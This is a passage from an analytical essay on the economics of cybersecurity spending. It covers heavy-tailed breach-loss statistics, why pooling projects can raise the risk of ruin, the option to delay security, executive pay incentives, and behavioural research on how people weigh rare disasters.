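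Wheatley and colleagues agreed that the frequency of large breaches had been roughly stable but found that their sizes were getting more extreme. They studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records from 2007 to April 2015, which accounted for 99% of all records lost. The tail index fell from 0.57 to 0.37 over the period. They also found evidence of a maximum breach size of about 200 million records, which would make the average size finite however low the index is.

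The average then depends heavily on the maximum, which is hard to estimate. Wheatley and colleagues expected the maximum to grow by half within five years, to around 300 million records. In 2019, *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* cited breaches of more than a billion records. With an index of 0.37, raising the maximum from 200 million to a billion nearly triples the average.

In the same 2019 paper, a lognormal tail and a power law with a maximum fit the sizes of hacking breaches since 2014 so similarly that statistical tests could not distinguish them. This helps explain why researchers disagree. The choice matters most for breaches larger than any yet seen, for which there are no data.

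In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each hit several companies at once. They measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. Their power-law fit corresponds to a tail index of 0.74, although a lognormal distribution fitted slightly better. Extrapolating from the power law, they expect an event with losses of about $200 billion once every 206 years on average. When they repeated the calculation on resampled data, the standard deviation was 621 years, so the estimate is very rough.

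These studies all counted records or victims, but executives need to know the loss in dollars. Bigger breaches usually cost more in total, but the Cyentia Institute has found that the cost rises more slowly than the number of records, so the tail is less heavy in dollars than in records. If the cost grew with the square root of the number of records, a tail index of 0.7 for records would become 1.4 for dollars, and the average loss would be finite.

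Evidence from losses measured in money is mixed on whether the average loss is finite. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analysed cybercrime complaints and reported a "tail index" of 0.81. That figure is the reciprocal of the index used here, so the equivalent value is about 1.24, which implies a finite average. But *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* points to statistical modelling in which the average may be infinite for some kinds of incident and company.

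No company can lose an infinite amount, since its private loss can't exceed what it is worth. In practice, a very low index means that the average of past losses never settles, because sooner or later a new loss is large enough to move it. An executive who faces such losses can't get a reliable average by collecting data on more ordinary breaches. It is better to estimate the chance and cost of a very large breach separately, even if both numbers are rough.

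### What a short record does to the decision

A manager at the example company who bases the budget on the typical $10 million breach will think the basic programme saves only $0.05 million per project, and will refuse to pay $0.125 million for it. But the average breach costs $50 million, so the programme saves $0.25 million per project, twice its cost.

The manager might make this mistake even after averaging the costs of every breach on record. Suppose the record contains six breaches. One breach in ten costs $410 million, so the chance that none of the six cost that much is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53%.

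| Large breaches among the six | Chance | Average on record | What the manager buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | $10 million | Nothing |
| One | 35% | $77 million | The basic programme |
| Two or more | 11% | $143 million or more | The strong programme |

The basic programme is worth buying if the average is above $25 million, and the strong one is worth the extra cost if the average is above $100 million. A manager who follows the data therefore makes the right choice only about a third of the time. Underspending is the more common error, but a company that has recently had two very bad breaches will tend to overspend.

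The company can't realistically wait for more data. Without a security programme, the 20 projects have one breach every five years on average, so six breaches would take about 30 years. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one large breach, the company would need 29 breaches, or about 145 years of records. So it has to use data on other companies' losses, with all the biases described above.

### AI-run attacks

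Most of these figures come from attacks that predate the latest AI models. IBM found that one in four malicious breaches in its 2026 study was AI-enabled, mostly through deepfake impersonation and AI-enabled malware. That share was up 56% from the previous year, which implies an earlier share of about 16%. These breaches cost $6 million on average, roughly $1 million more than breaches in general.

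IBM's data can't show whether AI has made breaches more common, by 25% or any other amount, because the sample consists only of organisations that had a breach. The increase in malicious breaches could be anywhere from zero, if attackers would have carried out all the AI-enabled ones anyway, to a third, if none of them would have happened without AI.

Verizon (2026) reported that 31% of breaches began with an intruder exploiting a software vulnerability. For the first time in the report's 19 years, this was more common than starting with stolen passwords or other credentials. AI tools that find flaws quickly could contribute to such a change, but the data are from 2025, before the latest models. One method's share can also grow simply because another becomes less common.

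At the example company, a rise of a third would take the yearly chance of a breach without a programme from 1% to 1.33%. The best amount to spend per project would rise from $0.125 million to about $0.164 million. The strong programme would be as good a choice as the basic one only if the chance reached 2%. The executive can therefore choose between the two programmes by judging whether AI is likely to double the risk, without a precise forecast. AI may also help defenders, in which case each dollar of security would buy more protection.

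A sudden doubling is quite possible. In Ebel and Mitra's example, attackers leave a company alone if fewer than about 9.5% of attempts would succeed. If AI cut the cost of an attempt from $10,000 to $1,000, that threshold would drop to about 1%. A company where 5% of attempts would succeed would then go from no attacks to many, with no warning in its own record.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Matthews (2026), in *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*, wrote that it could be the biggest crypto theft ever. It was about four times the size of the $1.5 billion theft from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. The FBI blamed both thefts on TraderTraitor, a North Korean unit (for the Binance case, see CNA's *Binance says it has covered 90% of losses from $6.3 billion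 hack*, 2026). Binance's investigation described an intrusion that lasted months. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), a tampered software download, a fake recruitment process and Binance's internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets.

The final loss may be lower than $6.3 billion. That figure includes about $3 billion that had been frozen on blockchain networks, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Puts Breach Impact at $6.3 Billion, Including Frozen Assets* (2026), and Binance may recover some or all of it. In the meantime, Binance bought replacement tokens with its own funds and had covered $6 billion by November 1, according to AsiaOne's *Binance says it has covered 90% of losses from $8b hack* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars.

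Binance promised to repay customers in full and bear the loss itself, but many still moved their assets elsewhere. After the exchange reopened withdrawals, customers took out a net $3.6 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Binance details US$3.6 billion in net outflows after cyber theft* (2026). Because that money belonged to the customers, the withdrawals cost Binance only the fees it would have earned if they had stayed. Most breach databases omit this kind of indirect loss.

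Binance's own history would have been a poor guide to a loss of this size. Matthews noted that in 2022 an attacker created about $570 million worth of tokens on its platform and got away with around $115 million. The 2026 theft was 55 times that $115 million, and would still be nearly 30 times as large if Binance recovered everything that was frozen. It would also change the averages that other companies rely on. Adding it to a thousand losses averaging $14 million would raise the average to about $20 million.

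The worst breaches could be attacks meant to cause damage rather than thefts. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models two types of attacker. The first wants profit and attacks targets at the edges of the financial system. The second wants to do as much damage as possible and attacks the infrastructure that everyone shares. If the second type has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding in a given year, the worst 0.1% of outcomes consist entirely of its attacks, however common or costly ordinary thefts are. Nearly all recorded incidents come from the first type, so collecting more of them does not correct estimates of the worst losses. The paper's theorem doesn't give the probability of a destructive attack, so an executive who wants to allow for one has to rely on judgement.

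## Adding up the risk across a portfolio of projects

A breach that would ruin one project can be an ordinary setback for a company with twenty. The project's head and the executive above them can therefore agree on the chance and cost of a breach and still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it.

The economist Richard Thaler came across a similar disagreement in a workshop with the heads of 22 magazines owned by one publisher. He offered each of them a hypothetical investment with an even chance of earning the parent company $2 million or losing it $1 million. Only three accepted, according to BusinessDay, but the chief executive wanted all 22 to do so. Each investment earns $0.5 million on average, so together they would earn $11 million. If the outcomes are independent, the company has about a 7% chance of losing money overall, which happens only if seven or fewer of the 22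 succeed. But each magazine head faced a 50% chance of being responsible for a $1 million loss.

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) attributed this caution to a tendency to treat every decision as unique and overlook how risks even out when combined. Lovallo later tested the effect at an investment bank. Results would have been 32% better if everyone there had applied the chief executive's tolerance for risk, according to an interview on MBA Depot. The explanation given in the same interview is that a chief executive with 20 or 30 bets can tolerate a few failures, while the head of a business unit has only one bet.

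In Thaler's story, the managers' caution costs the company money because they refuse good investments. With security, the same caution can lead them to buy more protection than the company wants.

### One project and twenty

Each project at the example company earns $5 million a year on average, before security costs and breaches. An ordinary $10 million breach wipes out two years of that profit, and a large one wipes out 82 years. A project head who expects a breach to end the project has good reason to pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, just as a homeowner does when buying fire insurance.

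As calculated earlier, the strong programme is worth its extra cost only if a breach costs at least $100 million on average, twice the actual average of $50 million. A project head might well consider a breach as bad as a guaranteed loss of $100 million, but for the executive, the extra spending still costs twice what it saves. McKinsey's *What I learned from Daniel Kahneman* gives the general rule that a company should judge a project by how much risk it adds to the whole portfolio, and one more $50 million loss adds little to the risk of a company this size.

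Even an executive who dislikes risk can reach this conclusion. Suppose the company is worth $1 billion, ten times its yearly profit, and its owners have all their money in it. Daniel Bernoulli suggested in 1738 that people value wealth by its logarithm, so that each dollar lost hurts more than the one before (Chen and Wang, 2024, *Infinite-mean models in risk management*). By this rule, losing $410 million hurts as much as losing $528 million would if every dollar hurt as much as the first. The average breach then counts as about $62 million instead of $50 million, still well below $100 million. Shareholders who own many other companies would care even less about the risk.

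*Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* (2019) uses "risk-seeking" only for choices that accept a worse average outcome in order to gamble, such as preferring an even chance of losing $2,100 to a certain loss of $1,000. By that definition, refusing the basic programme would be risk-seeking, since it saves twice what it costs. Refusing the strong programme isn't, because the company is better off on average without it.

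### How much the total can vary

The executive's calculation relies on bad years in one project being offset by good years in the others. The usual measure of how well this works is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a year's losses tend to be from their average. It is the square root of the variance. For one project without a security programme, in millions of dollars, the variance is

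$$\sigma^2 = 0.009 \times 10^2 + 0.001 \times 410^2 - 0.5^2 \approx 169$$

The standard deviation for one project is therefore $13 million, or 26 times its expected loss of $0.5 million. If breaches occur independently across the 20 projects, their variances add up to about 3,375, and the standard deviation for the company is $58 million. This is about six times the company's expected loss of $10 million, so its losses are much steadier, relative to their average, than one project's. The company's standard deviation is also less than its yearly profit, whereas a single project's is more than double that project's profit.

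When losses are not independent, the formula needs their correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the projects have nothing to do with each other and 1 if they always lose the same amount in the same year:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{n\left(1 + (n-1)\rho\right)}$$

With 20 projects and a correlation of 1, the result is 20 times $13 million, or $260 million. Pooling then achieves nothing.

A single system that exposes all 20 projects at once can produce this result only if a breach costs the same in every project. The total would then be $200 million nine times out of ten and $8.2 billion otherwise. If the same intruder got into every project but the cost varied between projects, the correlation would be about 0.15 and the standard deviation $113 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year in all of the following cases.

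| How breaches strike | Standard deviation | Yearly chance of losing $1 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each project separately | $58 million | 1 in 890,000 |
| Four login systems with five projects behind each | $73 million | 1 in 2,700 |
| One system behind all 20 projects, costs vary by project | $113 million | 1 in 160 |
| One system behind all 20 projects, same cost in each | $260 million | 1 in 1,000 |

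A shared system can make a ruinous year thousands of times more likely without changing the expected loss, so an executive who looked only at the expected loss would miss the danger. The standard deviation is an imperfect guide too. A few enormous losses dominate its calculation, so it is highest when every project has the same cost, even though ruin is less likely then than when costs vary.

Adding more projects wouldn't solve the problem, because with a correlation of 0.15, the standard deviation per project can't fall below 38% of a single project's, even if the company has thousands.

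### What projects share

The most obvious shared system is the login. Many companies let employees use one account for everything, and a few administrators can reset anyone's password. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account can enter every project that relies on that login. Suppliers create a similar link, because an attacker who tampers with a software update can reach every project that installs it. A cloud account may hold several projects' servers along with their backups, so someone who steals its key can destroy both. Unconnected projects can also be breached together if they all run the same program and someone finds a flaw in it.

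In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware hit British hospitals, spreading from one computer to the next through a flaw in Windows. Separate organisations ran the hospitals, much as separate managers run a company's projects, but many used the same unpatched software. *Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* (Chronopoulos et al., 2018) notes that many patients had trouble getting treatment, mostly because of long delays. An estimate that treated each hospital's risk as independent would have made an attack on so many at once look almost impossible.

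In Verizon's insurance data, the largest claims were far bigger among those from attacks and failures that spread through widely used software than among claims in general. Insurers face a problem similar to the executive's, because customers who depend on the same cloud provider may all claim at once. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) adds a factor to the standard method of choosing a portfolio so that it also protects against failures that hit many customers together. It does not try to estimate the probability of extreme losses directly, because there have been too few such events. An executive has data on even fewer, but can at least count how many projects depend on each login system, supplier and cloud account.

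Shared systems also change which security is worth buying. Suppose protecting the login shared by all 20 projects costs the same as protecting one project, and a breach of it costs $1 billion on average. Moving from the basic to the strong programme then costs $0.25 million and saves $2.5 million a year, or about $2 million if the company can't lose more than the $1 billion it is worth. So an executive who rightly refuses the strong programme for each separate project should still buy it for the shared login, even if protecting that login costs several times as much as protecting a project.

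Gordon and Loeb's formula puts the best amount to spend on the shared system at about $1 million a year, which reduces the chance of a breach to 0.11%. Spending and expected loss then total $2.1 million a year, compared with $7.5 million for 20 separate systems that each have the basic programme. On average, it is cheaper to share one system and defend it well. But the company would still have about a 1 in 1,500 chance each year of losing everything, compared with about 1 in 7 million with separate systems. These figures also make the shared system look safer than it is, because a system that gives access to 20 projects is worth more to an attacker, who will try harder to get in.

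### When pooling makes large losses more likely

No breach at the example company costs more than $410 million. If losses are heavy-tailed and have no such limit, pooling helps less and can even do harm.

Suppose *n* independent losses follow a power law with tail index α. Their average exceeds a high threshold *x* when their total exceeds *nx*. With heavy tails, this nearly always happens because one loss exceeds *nx* by itself. Any of the *n* losses could do so, but each is *n*^α times less likely to exceed *nx* than to exceed *x*. Therefore

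$$P(\text{average} > x) \approx n \times n^{-\alpha} \times P(X > x) = n^{1-\alpha}\,P(X > x)$$

A company with 20 equal projects can bear a total loss 20 times as large as one project can, so the relevant figure is the average loss per project. If the index is 1.5, that average is 0.22 times as likely to exceed a high threshold as the loss from a single project. If the index is 0.7, it is 2.5 times as likely.

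The next table applies this to the example company. It compares the chance that a standalone $50 million project loses more than it is worth with the same chance for the whole $1 billion company. Each project still has a 1% chance of a breach per year, independent of the others. In the two power-law cases, the smallest breach costs $1 million.

| Size of losses | One project alone | The company of 20 | Ratio |
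|---|---|---|---|
| Example company's figures | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.001 |
| Power law, index 1.5 | 0.0028% | 0.0006% | 0.22 |
| Power law, index 0.7 | 0.065% | 0.16% | 2.5 |

If the index is 0.7, a company that combines 20 projects is more likely to fail than one of the projects would be by itself. An executive used to the example company's figures will instead expect combining them to reduce the risk of ruin a thousandfold.

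The economist Rustam Ibragimov proved a result of this kind for the family of stable distributions in his 2005 doctoral thesis, and *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) mentions an earlier proof for two losses with an index of one half. In *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022), Chen, Embrechts and Wang showed that for power-law losses with an index of 1 or below, pooling is worse at every threshold, however low. So anyone who prefers smaller losses should prefer a single loss to an average of several, whatever their attitude to risk.

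The proof starts with a simple case. Suppose two independent losses each have an index of 1 and a minimum of $1 million, so that each has a 10% chance of reaching $10 million. Their average reaches $10 million whenever either loss reaches $19 million, because the other is at least $1 million. Each has a 1 in 19 chance of reaching $19 million, so the chance that at least one does is 10.2%, which is already higher than the 10% for a single loss. Adding the cases in which both losses are fairly large but neither reaches $19 million brings the chance that the average reaches $10 million to 11.5%.

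Chen and colleagues explain that a business that shares its losses with others bears only part of each loss but bears losses more often. If the average loss is finite, the smaller shares can make up for the greater frequency, so pooling can't be worse at every loss threshold. If the average is infinite, the smaller shares never make up for the frequency. The result also holds when each loss occurs only if a rare event, such as a breach, triggers it, whether those events are separate or shared.

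The opposite is true for profits. If a few projects might earn enormous sums, spreading money across many projects improves the chance of a high average return. A company can therefore be right to run 20 ventures for their profits, even though doing so is a poor way to spread heavy-tailed losses.

If 20 projects share systems in such a way that they always lose the same amount, their average loss equals the loss of one project. This is worse than having independent losses when the index is 1.5, but better when it is 0.7. Chen and Wang cite research that found the same pattern for some weaker forms of dependence. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (2026) shows that pooling can also make matters worse for businesses that face a common "background" risk as well as their own.

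The penalty for pooling can remain even though a company can't lose more than it is worth. In *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024) showed that the penalty remains when each loss is limited, if the limit is high enough. With 20 equal projects, pooling is still worse for every total loss up to the largest that a single project can cause. At the example company, if one project's breach can use up the whole $1 billion, the penalty applies all the way to bankruptcy.

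But if each project were a separate company that could lose only its own $50 million, the group could lose $1 billion only if all 20 lost everything. Pooling would protect the group very well, although much of the damage would fall on people outside it. The executive therefore needs to know whether losses from a breach in one project can use up the money of the other 19.

The limit also makes the average loss finite. With an index of 0.7, a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $1 billion, the average is about $24 million. An executive who cares only about averages can therefore still calculate an expected loss and choose the security that minimises the total cost. But having many projects no longer ensures that a company can absorb whatever happens to one of them, which is the usual reason for caring only about averages.

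How much this matters depends on the tail index, and estimates of it vary. Chen and colleagues cite studies that put it between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses, while the cybercrime complaints described earlier imply about 1.24. At 1.24, a portfolio of 20 independent projects is about half as likely as a single project to suffer a ruinous loss, which is far less protection than most executives would expect. A director who is told that the size of the portfolio makes security unnecessary should ask for an estimate of the largest loss one project could cause.

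### Securing projects early or late

A company with many projects can also save money by delaying security spending, since most new projects fail and a closed project no longer needs protection. Venture in Security's *Not getting incentives right can kill a security initiative* puts the chance that a new company fails within a few months at 90–99% or higher. It argues that failing to find the right way into the market is a bigger risk at that stage than a breach.

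Suppose the example company's 20 projects are all new and only two will survive the first year. The basic programme for all 20 costs $2.5 million, or $125,000 per project. If the company waits and secures only the survivors, it can spend up to $1.25 million on each, ten times the early price, before waiting becomes more expensive. This break-even multiple is 1 divided by the share of projects that survive, so it would be four if five of the 20 survived and a hundred if one in a hundred did.

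This calculation leaves out breaches during the first year. Without the programme, each project has an extra 0.5% chance of a breach that year. At the usual average of $50 million per breach, the 20 projects would lose an extra $5 million, and waiting would be a mistake even if the later fix were free. But a new project has few customers and little data to steal. If the average breach cost only $5 million, the extra loss would be $0.5 million, and the company could still pay up to $1 million to fix each surviving project later. Waiting makes sense only if the average first-year breach would cost less than $25 million.

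In *Information Security Expenditures and Real Options* (2003), Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn gave a more general argument for delay. They argued that it can be rational for companies to increase security spending only after a breach, as they often do, even though this looks careless. A company that puts off an expensive purchase can still make it later, when it knows more, and that option has value. Financial economists call this a real option, because it works like the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. In *Optimal Timing of Information Security Investment* (2010), Tatsumi and Goto added this idea to the Gordon-Loeb model to work out when a company should invest as well as how much.

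An example shows why the option to wait has value. Suppose a security system costs $1.5 million per project, lasts ten years and halves the chance of a breach. The company thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%. The system would save $0.05 million a year in the first case and $0.45 million in the second. Ignoring interest, buying it now would save an average of $1 million over ten years, after subtracting the purchase price. If the company could learn the true chance by waiting a year, it would buy the system only in the high-risk case and save an average of $1.275 million over the same ten years. Waiting costs an average of $0.25 million in lost protection, but it gives the company a 50% chance of avoiding a purchase that would not pay for itself.

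The company may learn almost nothing from waiting a year. After a year without a breach, the probability that the project is the high-risk kind falls only from 50% to 49.6%. A breach would raise it to 90%, but a breach costs $50 million on average. Waiting works much better when the company can learn what it needs without a large loss, such as whether a project will survive or whether another company's breach reveals a weakness that both have.

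Better technology can be another reason to wait. Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard (2021), in *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies*, extended the Gordon-Loeb model to several periods and argued that more productive tools reduce the best amount to spend. But the effect depends on how productive security already is. If each dollar became twice as productive at the example company, the best amount per project would fall from $0.125 million to about $0.114 million. At a company where security was only half as productive, the same improvement would raise the best amount from about $0.104 million to $0.125 million, because more of the spending would pay for itself.

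The prospect of better tools is also no reason to skip a programme that the company pays for yearly, since it can buy the current version now and switch later. Waiting helps only when buying now would make it hard to switch. In a related result, Chronopoulos and colleagues find that the option to invest in security becomes more valuable in their model when a patch is more likely.

The break-even price leaves out several drawbacks of adding security late. A late fix can't undo the theft of designs or customer records. It may also cost far more than it would have at the start, for example if a product was built without proper limits on who could see what and engineers have to rebuild it after thousands of customers have started using it. And the company may never make the fix. Venture in Security describes how a young company concentrates on finding a product that sells, then on winning its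 first customers, and then on growth, so security is never the top priority. Because a plan to wait can mean that the work is never done, an executive who approves one should set the date or the number of customers at which the money becomes available.

The calculation changes most if a neglected project gives access to the rest of the company. Suppose the 20 new projects have nothing worth stealing, but they share a login system with an established business where a breach costs $50 million on average. Leaving them unprotected for a year causes an average of 0.1 extra breaches. If all of these breaches spread to the established business, the extra expected loss would be $5 million, twice the $2.5 million cost of securing all 20 projects at the start. If fixing the two surviving projects later costs $0.5 million each, waiting costs more than securing everything at the start if more than 30%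 of the breaches spread.

It may be cheaper to separate new projects from the established business than to secure every one. A new project can have its own logins and cloud account, and its staff can test software on invented records instead of customer data. An intruder who gets in will then find little to take and no way into the established business, so the company can safely wait to see which projects survive before securing them. It also has to close the accounts and shut down the servers of the 18 that fail, because a forgotten server with a working password is as useful to an intruder as one still in use.

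## Working out what the executive personally gains and loses

So far, the executive has chosen whatever is best for the company on average. But security spending that makes financial sense for the company can leave the executive who approves it with less money.

### A bonus that stops at zero

Suppose the example company's executive earns a yearly bonus of 1% of profit, after subtracting security costs and breach losses. In a year with neither, the bonus is $1 million. If the company makes a loss, the executive gets no bonus but doesn't have to pay anything back.

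Without a security programme, the company has a 98.02% chance of getting through the year without a $410 million breach. Such a year still brings 0.18 ordinary breaches on average, and each takes $100,000 off the bonus, which leaves about $982,000. In any other year the bonus is zero. The average is therefore

$$0.9802 \times \$982{,}000 \approx \$962{,}500$$

The basic programme raises the chance of avoiding a large breach to 99.00%, but its cost lowers the average bonus in years without one to about $966,000. The average across all years falls to about $956,400.

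| Yearly average | No programme | Basic programme |
|---|---|---|
| Company's profit | $90 million | $92.5 million |
| Bonus of 1% of profit, never below zero | $962,500 | $956,400 |
| Bonus if the executive also paid 1% of any loss | $900,000 | $925,000 |

The programme saves the owners twice its cost but leaves the executive about $6,100 a year worse off. It reduces the executive's bonus by 1% of its cost, or about $25,000. Fewer ordinary breaches add back about $9,000, and fewer large ones add back nearly $10,000. The last figure is so low because the executive can't lose more than one year's bonus, about $1 million, even though 1% of a $410 million loss would be $4.1 million.

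The gap is small, so other consequences could close it. If a large breach cost the executive another $624,000, for instance through dismissal, the programme would be personally worth buying. An executive who owned about 0.25% of the company would also break even, because their share of the owners' $2.5 million gain would be about $6,100. That stake would be worth about $2.5 million at the $1 billion company value used earlier. A director can make the same check on a real pay contract.

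### Owners can walk away too

Shareholders have limited liability, meaning they can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. This makes little difference if the largest breach costs $410 million and the company is worth $1 billion, but a large one when one system exposes all 20 projects.

If a breach then costs the same in every project, the total is either $200 million or, one time in ten, $8.2 billion. The owners can't lose more than $1 billion, so their share of the $10 million expected loss is only

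$$0.01 \times (0.9 \times \$200\text{ million} + 0.1 \times \$1{,}000\text{ million}) = \$2.8\text{ million}$$

Halving the chance of a breach would save the shareholders $1.4 million a year. If that takes the basic programme in all 20 projects, at $2.5 million, the shareholders themselves are better off without it. Lenders, suppliers and customers whom the bankrupt company can't pay would bear the other $7.2 billion of a large breach. Paying the executive entirely in shares would not help here, since the shareholders want the same thing as the executive.

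### Leaving before the loss arrives

An executive who stays for five years without buying any security has a 90% chance of never seeing a $410 million breach. In that case, refusing the basic programme adds about $16,000 to the average yearly bonus, or $80,000 over the five years. If the large breach comes in the sixth year, it reduces the successor's bonus.

The company could instead pay the executive 1% of the total profit over five years. A single large breach would then use up most of the $500 million earned, and nearly all of the loss would count against the executive's pay. Under this contract, buying the basic programme would make the executive about $23,000 a year better off on average. But the company would have to hold the money back until the five years were over, and apply the same rule to anyone who left early.

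Owners can leave early as well. Suppose they plan to sell the example company after five years to a buyer who cannot judge its security and will pay ten times the profit of a quiet year. Skipping the basic programme costs the owners $2.5 million a year on average, or $12.5 million by the sale. But it also raises the profit of a quiet year by $2.5 million, which adds $25 million to the price. The owners come out $12.5 million ahead, and the buyer gets a company with twice the risk of a breach.

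Executives are most tempted to accept a security risk when the reward is immediate and personal. Schneier (2015), in *Security vs. Business Flexibility*, discussed a survey in which 71% of respondents said that security was at least as important as business flexibility. When asked about the biggest deal of their lives, 69% of the same respondents said they would accept a potential security threat to get it. Schneier called this "a perfectly reasonable result" and said he would do the same. The choice is reasonable for the person who closes the deal, but whether it is reasonable for the company depends on the size of the threat, which the question did not specify.

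### Learning from quiet years

Even with a fair contract, an executive could misjudge the risk of a large breach after enough years without one. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested how people treat rare events that they learn about from experience. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa problems that each required a choice between two options. Half the students read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice for real money. Each student faced three of the six problems, so 25 students saw each version of a problem.

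The problem most like a security budget offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose it, compared with 28% of those who had pressed the buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if experience made people give rare events too little weight.

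Much of the explanation is that people stopped looking too soon. The median student pressed each of the two buttons about seven times per problem, for a total of 15 presses, and 78% saw the rare event less often than expected from its true probability. An executive learns even more slowly. If the example company had no security programme, its executive would have to work there for 35 years to have a better than even chance of seeing a large breach.

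Accurate figures would solve the problem if small samples were the whole explanation. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error does account for the difference, while Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that people underweight rare events even beyond that. An experiment described by Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, supports Barron and Ursino. The participants knew the odds throughout and chose 25 times between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. Before they saw any results, 51% chose the certain loss. After five rounds of feedback, 65% gambled. The two options had the same average loss, so switching was not a mistake, but the participants switched without learning anything new about the odds. This is a problem for Sloan's proposal to improve security decisions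 with better data, since an executive could have excellent data and still give it less attention after each quiet year.

The experiments used small bets with a 5% or 10% chance, which is much higher than the yearly chance of a ruinous breach. They show the direction in which experience shifts people's choices, but an executive with colleagues, auditors and a written risk estimate may be less affected than a student.

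### What prospect theory predicts

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known account of how people actually choose between risks. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present position. Losses hurt more than equal gains please, and each extra dollar of loss hurts a little less than the one before. People also treat small probabilities as larger than they are. Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting the optimal resource allocation to cybersecurity and cyber insurance*, use the standard formula for the weight that a probability *p* receives:

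$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\beta}}{\left(p^{\beta} + (1-p)^{\beta}\right)^{1/\beta}}$$

They give 0.65 as a typical value of β. A 1% chance of a breach then gets a weight of 4.7%, and a 0.5% chance gets 3.1%. The basic programme therefore seems to remove about three times as much risk as it really does. With the typical values for the theory's other parameters, someone responsible for a single project at the example company would buy even the strong programme, which the owners don't want.

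According to prospect theory, people gamble to avoid a likely loss but tend to pay to avoid an unlikely one, which is one reason they buy insurance. Schneier's point that people would rather gamble than accept a certain loss therefore applies when the loss they are gambling on is likely. In Kahneman and Tversky's study, as Erev reports, only 20% of participants preferred a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000 to a certain loss of 5. So prospect theory doesn't explain why an executive who has just read a good risk estimate would spend too little. The experiments on experience offer a better explanation, because they apply to an executive who read the estimate years ago and has seen nothing happen since.

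Joshi and colleagues also compare prospect theory with expected utility theory, the usual model of a rational, cautious decision-maker. A fully insured company always spends less on security under prospect theory. In their numerical examples, a company with no insurance, or with insurance that covers 80% of the loss, spends much more under prospect theory. They assume that managers decide as if the company's money were their own, so the results don't account for bonuses or tenure.

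### Games for security managers

Researchers have also tested whether job experience helps. Jalali (2017), in *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development*, built a computer game in which players run a company's security for five simulated years. Each year, they decide how much of the IT budget to spend on preventing, detecting and recovering from attacks, up to 5% on each. These capabilities take time to build, and money spent on them earns no profit. Players face five attacks and try to finish with the highest total profit. The attacks are the same in every run of the first level, but their timing and size are random in the second.

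Jalali published the study with Michael Siegel and Stuart Madnick in 2019. It compared 38 professionals, who averaged 15 years of experience, with 29 master's students who had none. Participants had ten minutes for each level, could replay it as often as they liked in that time, and completed 1,479 runs in total. The professionals did no better than the students in either level.

With only 67 players, the study could have missed a moderate advantage. Professionals who played more runs got better results (correlations of 0.35 in the first level and 0.32 in the second), and Jalali concludes that practice can teach managers to invest early. The students' correlations were slightly higher, at 0.39 and 0.34, but Jalali marks only the professionals' as statistically significant.

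The game tests patience better than it tests judgement about rare disasters, because five attacks in five years are not rare. Players who invested early made less profit at first and more once the attacks began, so a company that judged its managers after one year would have rewarded those who had not invested early.

*The best laid plans or lack thereof* (2021) found a similar lack of expert advantage in a large tabletop game about security spending. Security specialists suffered about as many incidents as risk experts, managers and board members, and teams with mixed backgrounds did no better than teams with similar backgrounds. A finance chief therefore has little reason to assume that the security department is a better judge of how much to spend than they are, although it will know far more about what to buy.

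In a newer game from MIT, the player is a chief executive who has to protect a fictitious organisation against ransomware, according to MIT CAMS (2025), the business school's cybersecurity research group. *Balancing Risk and Reward in Cybersecurity Investment Decisions* (Kim, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation game to identify five areas in which poor decisions often contribute to harmful incidents. The team's poster, *Combatting The Risk Reward Paradox to Manage Cyber Risk* (Kim, Zeijlemaker and Siegel), reports a result that is more useful to a director who sets bonuses, which is that strategies with similar profits can carry very different risks. The example company's profits are also similar in a quiet year, at $100 million without a programme and $97.5 million with the basic one, so a board that looked only at profit would judge the riskier year to be the better one.

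### Pay and jobs after a breach

Whether an executive has a personal reason to worry about a breach depends on what the board does afterwards. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) starts from a model in which everyone already understands the risk, so a breach is just bad luck and a company with enough money has no reason to change its policies. The paper then examines what companies actually did.

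Kamiya and colleagues studied 307 attacks on 224 American companies from 2005 to 2017 in which outsiders stole personal data. Share prices fell by an average of 0.84% in the three days around the announcement. The average fall was 1.09% if the thieves took financial information, such as card or social security numbers. Otherwise, it was too small to distinguish from chance. An executive with $10 million in company shares would lose about $84,000 from a 0.84% fall.

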